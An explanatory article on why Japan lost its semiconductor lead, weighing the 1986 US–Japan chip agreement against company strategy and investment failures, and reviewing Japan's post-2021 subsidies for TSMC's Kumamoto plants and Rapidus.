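# How Japanese officials and analysts view Japan's lost chip lead and the US–China contest

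## What chip lead did Japan have, and what is left of it?

Japan had the world's largest semiconductor industry in the late 1980s. Its companies' share of global chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to a tenth in 2019, and Japanese officials, industry bodies and scholars disagree about why. Their answers matter for policy because the Japanese government has spent heavily on rebuilding the industry since 2021. Japan now restricts exports of chipmaking machines, and its experience in the 1980s has become a point of comparison for China.

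### Chips and the companies that make them

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Japan's lead rested on DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory in which a computer holds the data it is using. DRAM is standardized, so one maker's chip can replace another's, and makers compete on price, quality and who brings out the next generation first. Logic chips, such as laptop processors and the accelerators that train AI models, process data instead of storing it.

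The chip industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a process node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors (tiny switches) into the same area. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States can make chips at 3 nm and 2 nm on a commercial scale, according to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025). All three authors work at the Australian National University, and Armstrong is also at RIETI, the Japanese research institute that published the paper.

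Chip companies once designed their products and made them in their own factories. As factories grew more expensive, design and manufacturing split into separate businesses. Fabless companies, such as Nvidia, design chips but own no factories, while foundries make chips that others design. TSMC, founded in 1987, is by far the largest foundry. Its charter bars it from designing or selling chips under its own name, and Negrine and colleagues think this won the trust of customers who feared that a Japanese manufacturer might copy their designs.

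### From half of world sales to a tenth

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which makes chip policy and runs export controls, gave its account of the fall in *半導体戦略（概略）* (2021), the outline of its semiconductor strategy. Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of US companies rose from 36.8% to 50.7%, and that of companies from the rest of Asia rose from 3.3% to 25.2%. In 1992 six of the ten largest sellers were Japanese: NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi and Matsushita. By 2019 the only Japanese company in the top ten was the memory maker Kioxia, in ninth place. On the same chart, METI suggested that Japan's share might one day be "almost 0%!?"

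These are shares of companies' sales and do not show where the chips are made. A processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan counts as American. So does the DRAM that the US company Micron makes in Hiroshima, at a plant it acquired when it bought the Japanese memory maker Elpida in 2013.

Japanese production stayed practically flat, rather than collapsing, while the world market grew enormously, according to Nishikawa Kazumi in *Japan Plots Semiconductor Comeback* (2023), an interview he gave as a senior METI official. Japanese companies did leave the DRAM business, however. They had about 80% of the world DRAM market in 1987, according to Negrine and colleagues. Samsung became the largest single maker in 1992, South Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1998, and NEC, Toshiba and others gave up the business around 2001.

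The newest regional figures are in METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性* (2025), a December 2025 summary of where its chip and digital strategy is heading. METI gives three sets of shares there, in time order:

| | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| United States | 51% | 53% | 53% |
| China | 2% | 4% | 7% |

METI doesn't date the columns, but they accompany a chart of the world market from 1999 to 2024, so the last column is best read only as "latest". The numbers also come from a different data provider than the 1988 and 2019 shares, so the two series should not be combined. Even so, the columns clearly show that Chinese companies have caught up with Japanese ones.

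### The dispute with the United States, 1985–1996

Japanese companies gained DRAM market share largely from US companies. The US share fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). Irwin, an American economist, was on the staff of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987. In 1985 computer sales slowed and memory prices collapsed. Of the US companies that sold DRAM on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

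The US industry complained about limited access to the Japanese market and about dumping, which broadly means selling abroad below cost or below a fair price. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned the US government over market access under Section 301, a trade law provision that allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. US producers had 83% of their home market and 55% of Europe's, but only 11% of Japan's. Micron filed a dumping case the same month, Intel and two others filed another in September, and in December the US Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening one itself.

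Irwin is sceptical of both complaints. Japanese companies also lost money and laid off workers in 1985, and about three-quarters of the fall in US companies' revenue came from weak demand. The association had little evidence for its complaint about access beyond the market shares.

Japan settled to avoid the penalties. The two governments signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement on 2 September 1986, to run until 31 July 1991. The main text is in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), which the world trade body of the time circulated to its members. Its chief terms were these:

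- The United States would suspend its dumping cases on newer DRAMs and on EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data without power.
- Japanese exporters would report their costs and prices to MITI, as METI was called until 2001. Japan would prevent exports to the United States below a "company-specific fair value". In practice this meant price floors, which the Commerce Department set for each company every quarter.
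- For sales to other countries, Japan would monitor costs and export prices "as appropriate".
- Japan would press its chip users to take advantage of foreign supply, and would set up an organisation to help foreign companies sell.
- Japan would open its state-sponsored chip research to foreign-owned companies established in Japan.

The best-known number was in a secret letter, not in this text. The letter has since been published as *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). Japan recognised the US industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. It said it thought this possible and would welcome it, but that the outcome depended on competition and the sellers' own efforts. Later summaries often omit these qualifications. For example, in *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial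 Policy from the 1970s to Today*, a blog post for the Washington think tank CSIS, Tomoshige treats the rise from 10% to 20% as a stipulation of the agreement.

The vagueness soon caused trouble. On 27 March 1987 Reagan, in his *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, announced tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese exports, because dumping in third countries had continued and access to Japan had not improved. Japan had hedged on both points in the negotiations. MITI also had no legal power to make companies cut output or buy foreign chips, as Irwin points out, and companies were slow to comply. The 100% tariffs took effect on 17 April and covered colour televisions, computers and power tools, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *100% Tariff Put on Some Japan Goods* (1987).

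The pricing rules did not last. In 1988, after a European complaint, a GATT panel ruled against Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries. DRAM prices soared in the United States, and computer makers there organised against the price floors. The two governments renewed the agreement in 1991 without the floors, and Washington agreed to lift the remaining sanctions, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, in *U.S., Japanese Near Agreement on Chip Pact Extension* (1991). The new text kept the 20% goal, now stated openly and with a deadline at the end of 1992, but called it "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor".

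Foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin thinks the likely reasons were pressure from MITI and a larger US presence in Japan. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* gives all the credit to Japanese buyers. It recalls a carmaker's purchasing manager who said bitterly that he had to buy the chips because the government asked, even if they ended up in the sea. Makimoto, who represented the Japanese industry in the 1996 talks that ended the arrangement, writes in his recollections, *日米半導体協定の終結交渉*, that the agreement cannot explain the whole rise but did work like a flywheel.

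By 1996 the foreign share was 30.6%, and Japan refused to renew the arrangement. In *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrangement*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the arrangement "has completed its role". It expired on 31 July, and two days later the governments agreed on a looser successor. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1996), the industries themselves would collect market data, other chip-producing countries could join the discussions, and there was no market-share target.

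### What Japanese companies kept

Japanese companies still hold strong positions in several kinds of chip. The table compares METI's figures for 2019 with those it published in December 2025.

| Chip | Use | METI, 2019 data | METI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensors | Turn light into pictures | Sony 54% | Sony 49.5% |
| Flash memory | Keeps data without power | Kioxia 19% | Kioxia 14.9% |
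| Microcontrollers | Run cars and factory machines | Renesas 18% | Renesas 15.5% |
| Power chips | Control current and voltage | Mitsubishi Electric 9%, Toshiba 6%, Fuji Electric 5% | Fuji Electric 3.4%, Mitsubishi Electric 2.8%, Toshiba 2.7% |

Every share is lower in the second column, but the comparison is rough because METI took the 2019 figures from a market research firm and compiled the later ones from interviews with companies. The drop in power chips seems partly due to a change of definition, since the share of the German market leader, Infineon, also falls from 26% to 17.8%.

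Japan lags in logic chips. In 2021, the newest logic lines on METI's list of Japanese plants made 40 nm chips, while TSMC was already producing at 5 nm. Japan had 84 chip factories, which Nishikawa says was more than any other country, but most were small, old and short of investment.

Japan's position is stronger in the equipment and materials that chipmakers buy. In 2021 METI put the Japanese share at about 90% for coating machines, 60% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresist. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. Another machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. METI calls such products chokepoint technologies because others need them and few can supply them. In 2021 it feared that their makers would follow new chip factories abroad.

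METI published figures in 2025 that put the 90% in context. Japanese companies do best in the smaller equipment markets. The market for coating and developing machines was worth about ¥420 billion in 2023, compared with about ¥3.6 trillion for the machines that project the pattern, where the Dutch company ASML had a 91% share. Across the main types of equipment, Japan had 28% of sales, against 37% for the United States, 27% for Europe and 6% for China. Japan's share had also fallen in two years, from 37% to 25% in etching and from 30% to 19% in thin-film deposition.

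Materials held up better. Between 2021 and 2023 the Japanese share of photoresist went from 77% to 78%, and that of wafers from 52% to 53%. (The 60% for wafers in METI's earlier paper came from a different source.)

### Why the subject came back

For years METI's digital policy had focused on applications of technology rather than on chips. Nishikawa said in the 2023 interview that the ministry began working in earnest on economic security (protecting supplies and technology from disruption or foreign pressure) in 2019, and that even then it was not looking at semiconductors in particular.

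In the summer of 2020 the United States tightened restrictions on chip sales to China's Huawei. As Nishikawa put it, "a big chunk of Japan's chip output stopped moving". That autumn a fire stopped an Asahi Kasei plant in Miyazaki, which made several hundred kinds of chips for products from cars to intercoms. Covid lockdowns closed chip plants elsewhere. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to a Samsung factory in Texas, and in March a fire broke out at Renesas's plant in Naka.

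Only the first of these shocks was geopolitical. Nishikawa concluded from them that accidents and natural disasters, as well as foreign governments, could suddenly cut off products the whole economy depended on. METI decided that same March to draft a chip strategy. He said that many Japanese still thought of their country as a semiconductor power, and that the ministry wanted to begin with an objective account of how far the industry had fallen.

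## Why do Japanese officials and analysts think the lead was lost?

METI gave its explanation on a single page of the June 2021 strategy, under the heading "main causes of the decline of Hinomaru semiconductors". (The Hinomaru is the Japanese flag.) The page comes straight after the chart on which the ministry asked whether Japan's share might fall to almost zero. It lists five causes, without estimating how much each contributed:

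- Defeat in memory through trade friction with the United States. Japanese chipmakers declined as trade restrictions tightened under the 1986 agreement. In the 1990s they then missed the industry's shift from memory to logic chips.
- Failure to separate design from manufacturing. From the late 1990s the logic business split into fabless companies and foundries. Japan's chipmakers were divisions of electronics groups that were themselves losing ground, and efforts to carve out and merge their factories ran into trouble.
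- Late digitalisation. PCs, smartphones and data centres spread around the world, but digital investment in Japan lagged. Chipmakers lacked customers at home, and Japan never built up the capacity to design the advanced chips it needed, so it now imports them.
- Reliance on all-Japanese research projects. Japan spent heavily on research from the late 1990s, but failed to build international alliances or open research networks like those around Imec in Belgium and Albany in New York State.
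- Shrinking private investment. After Japan's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, a long slump kept companies from investing boldly. South Korea, Taiwan and China meanwhile subsidised factories as well as research, and did so for many years.

The first item combines two claims. American pressure may have weakened Japanese companies in memory chips, but it doesn't explain why they were slow to move into logic chips.

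There is good evidence that investment fell. Japan's share of world chip investment dropped from 51% in 1990 to 6% in 2013, according to Chuma Hiroyuki of Seijo University in *半導体産業における日本勢の盛衰要因を探る* (about 2014). Subsidies abroad also affected costs. An American industry study, cited by the electronics industry association JEITA in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2022年版* (2022), found that a memory factory in Japan or the United States cost 20–40% more over ten years than one in South Korea, Singapore or China, and that government incentives accounted for much of the gap. JEITA was asking for subsidies, and warned that without them Japan's chip industry could disappear in about ten years.

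Late digitalisation is a weaker explanation on its own, because Japanese companies were losing customers to competitors as well as facing slow growth in demand at home. Nakaya Masao, then president of a Japanese chip research company and a specially appointed professor at Hitotsubashi University, gives figures for the 2000s in *日本半導体産業の課題* (2012). Between 2001 and 2010 chip consumption grew by 3.4% a year in Japan and by 15% in the rest of Asia. But Japanese companies' share of their home market also fell, from 73% to 58%, and their share of the rest of Asia fell from 19% to 14%.

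### Was the 1986 agreement to blame?

On 28 April 2022 Tamura Tomoko, a Communist member of the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, told a committee that the 1986 semiconductor agreement with the US had caused the downfall of Japan's chip industry. She said the agreement had effectively taken away Japan's right to set chip prices, according to Japan Press Weekly's *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan's semiconductor industry* (2022). She wanted the government to apply the lesson to Japan's economic independence. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio conceded that the industry had declined "with the semiconductor agreement with the U.S. as a trigger".

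Kishida conceded less in his reply than it may seem, since a trigger need not be the main cause. The wording is also a translation by a news service that covers left-wing movements.

Suzuki Kazuto, a professor at the University of Tokyo and director of the Institute of Geoeconomics, writes in *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance* (2025) that the agreement was "only one trigger" and that structural problems were the primary cause. A shorter version of his argument, the Institute of Geoeconomics' *In chip renaissance, Japan is learning from past mistakes*, calls the agreement "only one factor among many".

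Suzuki thinks the structural problem was that each Japanese company wanted to do everything itself, from design to the finished chip. Even a large electronics group struggled to keep paying for new factories for a single division, while TSMC could spread the cost over many customers and reinvest the profits. The Japanese government tried to pool the industry's engineers and factories in "all-Japan" projects, but Suzuki thinks the companies, as competitors, did not cooperate and held back their best people. METI instead criticizes such projects for being too closed to foreigners.

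Suzuki argues against the view that the agreement kept Japan out of the American market. That is the easiest criticism of the agreement to reject, because it set minimum prices for Japanese chips and did not ban them. Tamura's complaint about lost control over prices is closer to what the agreement did.

The dates are a bigger problem for her argument. Japan's share of world sales peaked in 1988, two years after the agreement. Nakaya says Japanese companies still outsold American ones until 1995 and lost first place only in the DRAM slump of 1996. His sales figures imply a Japanese share of about 28% in 2001 and 21% in 2010. METI puts the share at 50% in 1988 and 10% in 2019. Together, these figures suggest that over 40% of the fall came after 2001, about five years after the arrangement expired. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different data providers.

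### Could the damage have come later?

The trade agreement could explain losses long after 1996 only if it had lasting effects, such as weaker Japanese factories, stronger foreign rivals or a more timid government.

Chuma argues in detail that the agreement weakened the factories. He says it restricted Japanese supply, so DRAM regularly sold for three to four times what it cost to make. The average price per bit fell to a fifth of its starting level in the nine years under the agreement, and to 1/250 in the nine years after 1995. While prices were high, companies could stockpile unsold chips without worrying, since some types even rose in value.

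Japanese companies also put off building factories for 200 mm wafers, which were much more automated than 150 mm plants but cost nearly twice as much. Chuma's examples of the first 200 mm investments in Japan come from two American companies, IBM and Texas Instruments. At the same time, the United States and Europe were pressing Japanese companies to build factories abroad. Between 1987 and 1991, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and Matsushita invested in DRAM plants in the United States, Britain and Germany, mostly for 150 mm wafers. They later gave up all of these plants. When DRAM prices crashed from the end of 1995, frightened managers cut chip investment further, and most of the companies left the business around 2000.

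This account fits the dates but has gaps. The price floors ended in 1991, while Chuma treats 1986 to 1995 as a single period of restricted supply. His cost figures are partly assumptions. In his example of the one-megabit chip, he assumes that the chip cost a third of its price in 1986, and by 1995 the price is only about one and a half times the cost. High profits should also have made it easier to pay for new factories. Foreign pressure may have drawn some of the money abroad, but the companies themselves decided not to build 200 mm plants at home.

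The agreement may also have helped South Korean companies, because the price floors did not apply to them. A Korean company could sell DRAM in the United States slightly below the Japanese minimum price, win the order and still make a good profit to invest in its next factory. Akabane Jun, an economist at Chuo University in Tokyo, writes in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) that Korean companies did profit from this loophole. He draws on work by Nakamura Yoshiaki but gives no figures for the Korean profits, so it's hard to say how much the floors mattered. The timing is at least plausible, since Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992.

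But Samsung had other advantages. Akabane mentions the company's heavy investment and government support, and Chuma describes what it learned from others. Its 64-megabit chip of 1998 used a method acquired from NEC for storing more electric charge. Between 1996 and 1998, with help from an American professor, Samsung also cut the time needed to make such a chip from about 90 days to 30, while NEC and other Japanese companies still needed at least 60. None of this depended on the price floors, though profits from the 1980s may have helped to pay for it.

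JEITA thinks the agreement's lasting effect was on the Japanese government. It writes that governments from the 1990s on were wary of giving the industry strong support, partly because of the "trauma" of the friction with the United States, and that South Korea, Taiwan and China filled the gap. This could explain why Japan did not subsidise its factories as its neighbours did. METI draws that contrast in its fifth cause but does not explain it.

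JEITA gives no evidence of what officials were thinking, and its argument supports its own case for more subsidies. The government also wasn't consistently cautious. By METI's own account, it put large sums into research from the late 1990s, and in 2013 a state-backed fund took control of the struggling chipmaker Renesas. If there was a trauma, it probably held back subsidies for new factories more than spending on research or rescues.

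### What the companies missed

Chuma accepts many of the usual explanations, such as low investment, late adoption of the foundry model and an obsession with quality, but he thinks they often come close to restating the problem. He argues that the companies invested too little and adapted late because they concentrated on improving their own chips and did not see how the larger system around those chips was changing.

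His main example is the PC. The processor and memory exchange signals across a circuit board, and those signals began to deteriorate once processors ran faster than about 30 MHz. Makers of mainframes, the large computers used by companies and governments, could afford boards with many layers of wiring, and Hitachi used 20 or more. Intel wanted its processors to work in cheap PCs with only four layers. In the early 1990s, it persuaded other chipmakers to share models of how their chips behaved electrically, without revealing their internal design, and used these models to simulate whole boards.

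The memory makers that took part found out sooner which designs would work, but only Intel could see the whole system. Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu had learned a great deal from building their own mainframes and working closely with customers such as IBM. That knowledge was worth much less in the PC market, where DRAM became easier to standardise and its makers had to compete on price.

The market also began to change faster. PCs had used one type of DRAM for about nine years, but new types followed in 1995 and 1996, and Intel pushed for faster versions from 1998 on. Each generation of DRAM had held four times as much data as the one before until 1998, when Samsung brought out a 128-megabit chip with only twice the capacity of its predecessor. Samsung sold most of the first ones for small servers. Hitachi had noticed the demand too, but met it with an expensive package of two 64-megabit chips.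 By the time NEC and Toshiba followed Samsung in 1999, the price had fallen by more than 60%. Many Japanese engineers told researchers of Chuma's generation that they could have made the chip first.

Akabane also stresses that Japanese companies misjudged the market. They had succeeded with high-quality DRAM for mainframes and responded too slowly when PC makers wanted cheaper chips. Akabane thus places the failure within the memory business, whereas METI says the companies stayed in memory while the industry moved to logic. Samsung and Micron showed that memory could still be a good business.

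Japanese chipmakers were falling behind even in manufacturing. Chuma cites a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, from the first half of the 1990s, in which Japanese factories had fewer defects and higher output per worker than American ones, but were slower and more often late. US companies had developed factory software, partly with Pentagon money, that applied Toyota's principle of making only what the next step needs, and Samsung and TSMC adopted it. Japanese chipmakers kept their own systems until at least the late 1990s and tried to run every step at full capacity, so half-finished wafers piled up.

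Chuma's data also support METI's complaint about self-reliance. He counted US patents and patent applications from 1996 to 2006 for a Finnish-invented method of coating chips one layer of atoms at a time. Samsung had 769 and Micron 812. Elpida, which took over the DRAM businesses of NEC and Hitachi, had 57, and adding those companies' own patents hardly changes the total. Samsung had worked closely with the Finnish inventor's company and the Dutch company that bought it.

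### Why the decline continued after DRAM

Most Japanese companies had left DRAM by the early 2000s, but they kept losing market share. Their chip sales grew 4.2% a year between 2001 and 2010, compared with 7.7% for the world industry. Nakaya thinks they changed their product without changing how they worked.

The new product was the system chip, which combines a processor, memory and other functions. In DRAM, everyone knew what the chip should do, so companies won by making it smaller and cheaper. With system chips, the most valuable decision was what to make. Japanese companies often left that decision to the customer and built custom chips for individual buyers. The world market for these custom chips did not grow between 2001 and 2010, while the market for system chips that many customers could use grew by more than 10% a year. Japanese companies' share of the growing market fell from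 18% to 11%.

Nakaya blames a Japanese idea of service in which the supplier does whatever the customer asks. He also blames the parent companies, which had long treated their chip divisions as suppliers for their other products and gave too little thought to whether the chips made money.

Nakaya disagrees with Suzuki and JEITA, who think Japan combined its chip businesses too late. He compared the total sales and operating profits of 58 chip companies from 2003 to 2010 and found practically no correlation. He left out Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Qualcomm as special cases. The United States and Taiwan had more chip companies than Japan and were doing better. He thinks the problem was that Japanese companies all sold similar products to the same customers. He acknowledges that size matters for memory makers and others that produce a few products in huge numbers, so his result is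 weaker evidence against the mergers in DRAM than against those in other chips.

In the 2000s, Japan also lost market share in chips unrelated to the dumping cases of the 1980s. Its share fell from 52% to 41% in microcontrollers and from 49% to 37% in discrete chips, which perform a single function such as switching a current. Nakaya says buyers in emerging economies wanted cheaper chips, while Japanese companies kept aiming for higher quality. These losses are hard to trace to the 1986 agreement, except through the government's later reluctance to help.

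A strong yen is another common explanation, because it makes Japanese exports more expensive. Nakaya rejects this explanation for the early 2000s, when the industry was already doing badly at exchange rates similar to those of the late 1990s. He accepts that the yen's sharp rise after the 2008 financial crisis may have hindered a recovery. Akabane lists the strong yen among the reasons Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, along with falling demand and the company's heavy dependence on standard DRAM.

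### Washington, the companies and METI

Washington was responsible for the price floors and much of the pressure to buy foreign chips and build factories abroad. These measures probably did some harm and may have helped Samsung at an important time. But Japanese companies themselves made most of the decisions that Chuma, Nakaya and Akabane describe, such as ignoring the PC market, choosing custom chips and keeping outdated factory systems. They made the most damaging ones after the price floors had ended.

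METI's view is harder to classify, partly because it says little about its own role in its list. It criticises all-Japanese research without saying who organised it. In 1976 its predecessor, MITI, launched a joint project on advanced chip technology with NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba, which Akabane credits with strengthening the whole industry. Nakaya also sees a drawback, because the project led all these companies into DRAM and the industry later steered them all towards system chips, so they ended up with much the same skills and products. METI does admit in its 2021 strategy that a public research centre in Tsukuba needed better coordination, management and overall planning.

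The government also shares responsibility for the lack of factory subsidies. If JEITA is right about the trauma, American pressure explains why Japanese officials became cautious, but it does less to excuse their caution over the next 25 years, when the arrangement had expired and Japan's neighbours were openly paying for new plants.

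## What has Japan done to rebuild, and do its analysts think it has learned?

METI's first plan, in June 2021, was to invest in Japan's many small and ageing chip plants. Nishikawa explained in *Japan Plots Semiconductor Comeback* that some owners were just running old machines for as long as they could to keep cash coming in. By November the ministry had a much larger plan, with heavy subsidies for new factories.

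### Why METI turned to subsidies

Nishikawa says the actions of foreign governments were decisive. In early 2021 the Biden administration launched a multibillion-dollar programme for American chip factories, although the United States had generally criticised industrial policy. The European Commission was also preparing support. The prevailing view in Tokyo was that Japan would struggle even to keep its position without similar measures, and METI expected the country to stop being a significant producer by 2030.

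The ministry also needed political backing, since it "could hardly request that level of funding out of the blue". In May 2021 members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed a group, led by Amari Akira, to promote a chip strategy. Former prime minister Abe Shinzo, one of the group's advisers, wanted Japan to "do something on a completely different level".

According to Nishikawa, METI now wanted to secure supplies at home, whereas 20th-century industrial policy had sought to conquer foreign markets and earn foreign currency. If JEITA is right that friction with Washington had made Japanese officials wary of helping the industry, America's own subsidies removed much of the reason for caution.

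The November plan had three steps, which match METI's list of past mistakes fairly closely:

- Production at home. The government pays companies to build or expand chip plants in Japan, above all TSMC in Kumamoto. Japan had let investment shrink while its neighbours subsidised factories.
- Next-generation chips. A new company, Rapidus, is to make 2 nm logic chips with technology from IBM of the United States. Japan had missed the shift to logic and relied on research projects closed to foreigners.
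- Later technologies, developed with a wider group of partners. METI's main example is chips that carry signals by light as well as electricity. The link to the past is looser here, but Japanese companies had often noticed changes in the market too late.

None of these steps directly addresses the shortage of customers at home, which METI also listed as a cause of the decline. In December 2025, METI said it wanted new AI services to create demand for computing in Japan, and therefore for advanced chips.

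The budget has grown with the plan. The government set aside about ¥4.7 trillion for chips in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In November 2024 the cabinet approved at least ¥10 trillion for chips and AI over the seven years to fiscal 2030, according to METI, so the two sums overlap in fiscal 2024. About ¥6 trillion of the larger sum is for grants and research contracts, and the rest is for share purchases, loan guarantees and similar support. (Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so fiscal 2030 ends in March 2031.)

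### The Kumamoto plants

TSMC owns more than 80% of the company that runs the first Kumamoto plant, according to Akabane. Sony, the car-parts maker Denso and Toyota hold the rest. The plant shipped its first chips in December 2024 and makes logic chips at 22/28 nm and 12/16 nm for cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics. These nodes are new for Japan, where logic manufacturing had stalled at 40 nm, but Akabane notes that the rest of the world considered them advanced in the early 2010s.

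METI deliberately chose older nodes. If TSMC made 5 nm chips in Japan, Nishikawa asked in 2023, "who would it be selling them to?" Most of the buyers were abroad, and he saw little sense in subsidising a plant that would export most of its output. Sony needed logic chips for its image sensors, and he expected chips made on these older nodes to become standard in cars in the second half of the 2020s.

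In June 2022, METI approved a subsidy of up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first plant in Japan, about 37% of the plant's estimated cost of ¥1.3 trillion. The law allowed up to half. In return for the subsidy, the plant must stay in production for at least ten years. The subsidy is also often given as ¥400 billion, which is roughly what TSMC thought it needed, according to Nishikawa, who said he could not discuss the negotiations themselves. TSMC compared the higher cost of production in Japan with its problems in Taiwan, such as shortages of water, power and engineers, and worked out how much aid would give it a comparable profit.

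The second plant is due to ship its first chips between October and December 2027, with up to ¥732 billion in aid. METI and Akabane differ on what it will make. In February 2026 METI listed 6 nm, 12 nm and 40 nm chips, with no subsidy for the 40 nm line. Akabane, writing in April, expects 3 nm and 4 nm chips. METI's entry describes the plan it approved in February 2024, so TSMC may have changed its plans since. A 3 nm plant would again raise Nishikawa's question about who in Japan would buy the chips.

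### Rapidus

According to Akabane, Rapidus grew out of a phone call in the summer of 2020, when IBM proposed a 2 nm manufacturing project to Higashi Tetsuro, a former chairman of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. Higashi consulted Koike Atsuyoshi, then head of Western Digital's Japanese business, and the two took the idea to METI. The company started in August 2022, with Higashi as chairman and Koike as president.

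The foundry Rapidus licenses 2 nm technology from IBM, which has also helped train its staff. The Belgian research centre Imec is another partner. The task is extremely ambitious because chipmakers went through seven generations between 40 nm and 2 nm. Rapidus installed its first extreme-ultraviolet machine, which projects the finest circuit patterns, in December 2024. It started a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025 and announced working prototype transistors that July. It aimed to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028).

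Almost all the early money was public. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, put in only ¥7.3 billion between them at first. The government has supported Rapidus in two ways, by paying for research and by buying shares:

| | Research support | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2026 | About ¥2.4 trillion | ¥250 billion |
| Further plans | ¥300 billion under consideration for fiscal 2027 | ¥400 billion over fiscal 2027–2029 |

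The June figures come from Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026), a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press. METI disclosed the further ¥400 billion of share purchases in October, according to another Jiji report, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). The purchases would bring the state's total equity investment to ¥650 billion. More equity should make it easier for Rapidus to borrow from commercial banks.

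The government normally limits itself to 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus to avoid interfering with management, but its share can rise to 60% if the company gets into financial difficulty. Akazawa Ryosei, the minister in charge of METI, said in June that Japan "must ensure its success for the sake of national interest". That makes it harder for the government to withdraw if the project goes badly.

The news since then has been mixed at best. In July Rapidus had a 2 nm prototype and about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In November *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described trouble with SRAM, the small, fast memory built into a logic chip. Rapidus's transistors worked, but making working memory cells from them was reportedly much harder. The company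 called its research confidential and said it was on schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*.

On 3 December Rapidus postponed part of that schedule. It still plans to start making standard 2 nm chips in the second half of fiscal 2027, but high-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, citing Nikkei Asia). The immediate problem is the process design kit, the technical information customers need to design a chip for a particular factory. Rapidus had promised two kits in fiscal 2026, a standard one for uses such as cars and robots and another for AI data centres. An executive blamed the second kit's delay on customers' growing demands.

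That is probably only part of the explanation. Nikkei also found problems with stable mass production and slow progress on the memory cells, according to *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a summary of the Japanese reporting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. TSMC also starts with easier products, so a staged launch is not in itself a sign of failure. But TSMC has been making 2 nm chips for Apple since the summer of 2026, and the delay widens its lead.

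### The sales target

METI wants companies that make chips in Japan to have combined chip sales of more than ¥15 trillion in 2030, up from ¥5 trillion in 2020. In 2023, Nishikawa still gave the goal as more than ¥10 trillion. He expected the world market to grow from ¥50 trillion to ¥100 trillion over the same decade. On that forecast, meeting the current target would raise Japan's share from 10% to 15%.

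The industry once expected global chip sales to reach $1 trillion (about ¥151 trillion) in 2030, but they now look likely to reach that level in 2026, according to JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026). Japanese sales of ¥15 trillion would be about 10% of that market, and less if it keeps growing until 2030. METI presented a lower forecast in February 2026, of ¥139 trillion for 2030, which would make Japan's share about 11%. Japan could therefore triple its sales and still have roughly the same market share as when it started.

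Part of the difference comes from the exchange rate. The old forecast of ¥100 trillion was probably the same $1 trillion, converted when the yen was stronger. A weak yen also makes the target easier to reach, because chips priced in dollars bring in more yen.

The target is also a poor measure of whether Japanese companies are recovering, because it includes foreign-owned plants in Japan, such as TSMC's in Kumamoto and Micron's in Hiroshima. The figures for Japan's fall from a 50% share to 10% count only Japanese companies, so they can't be compared directly with the target. Including foreign-owned plants makes sense for a policy meant to secure supplies, but it would be misleading to present the result as a return to the 1980s.

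JEITA admits that Japan has not yet regained a market share above 10%. It also reports that the government intends to aim for ¥40 trillion in sales in 2040. That is about a fifth of the ¥190 trillion market JEITA expects in 2035, so meeting the new goal would require a real gain in share unless market growth speeds up again.

### Has Japan learned from its mistakes?

Suzuki thinks Japan has, on the whole, learned. In March 2025 he wrote for the Institute of Geoeconomics that the government had given up the "all-Japan" approach and now supported any company that produced in Japan, regardless of nationality. He also welcomed Japan's work with IBM and Imec.

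The factory subsidies support his view. By February 2026 METI had approved seven plans for plants making advanced logic and memory chips, with up to about ¥2.2 trillion in aid. Almost 90% of this was for TSMC and Micron. Rapidus fits his view less well. Its technology is largely American, but METI describes it as a company that brings together Japan's top engineers, with investment from major Japanese companies. The ministry also continues to use the phrase "all-Japan" for its efforts to train chip engineers.

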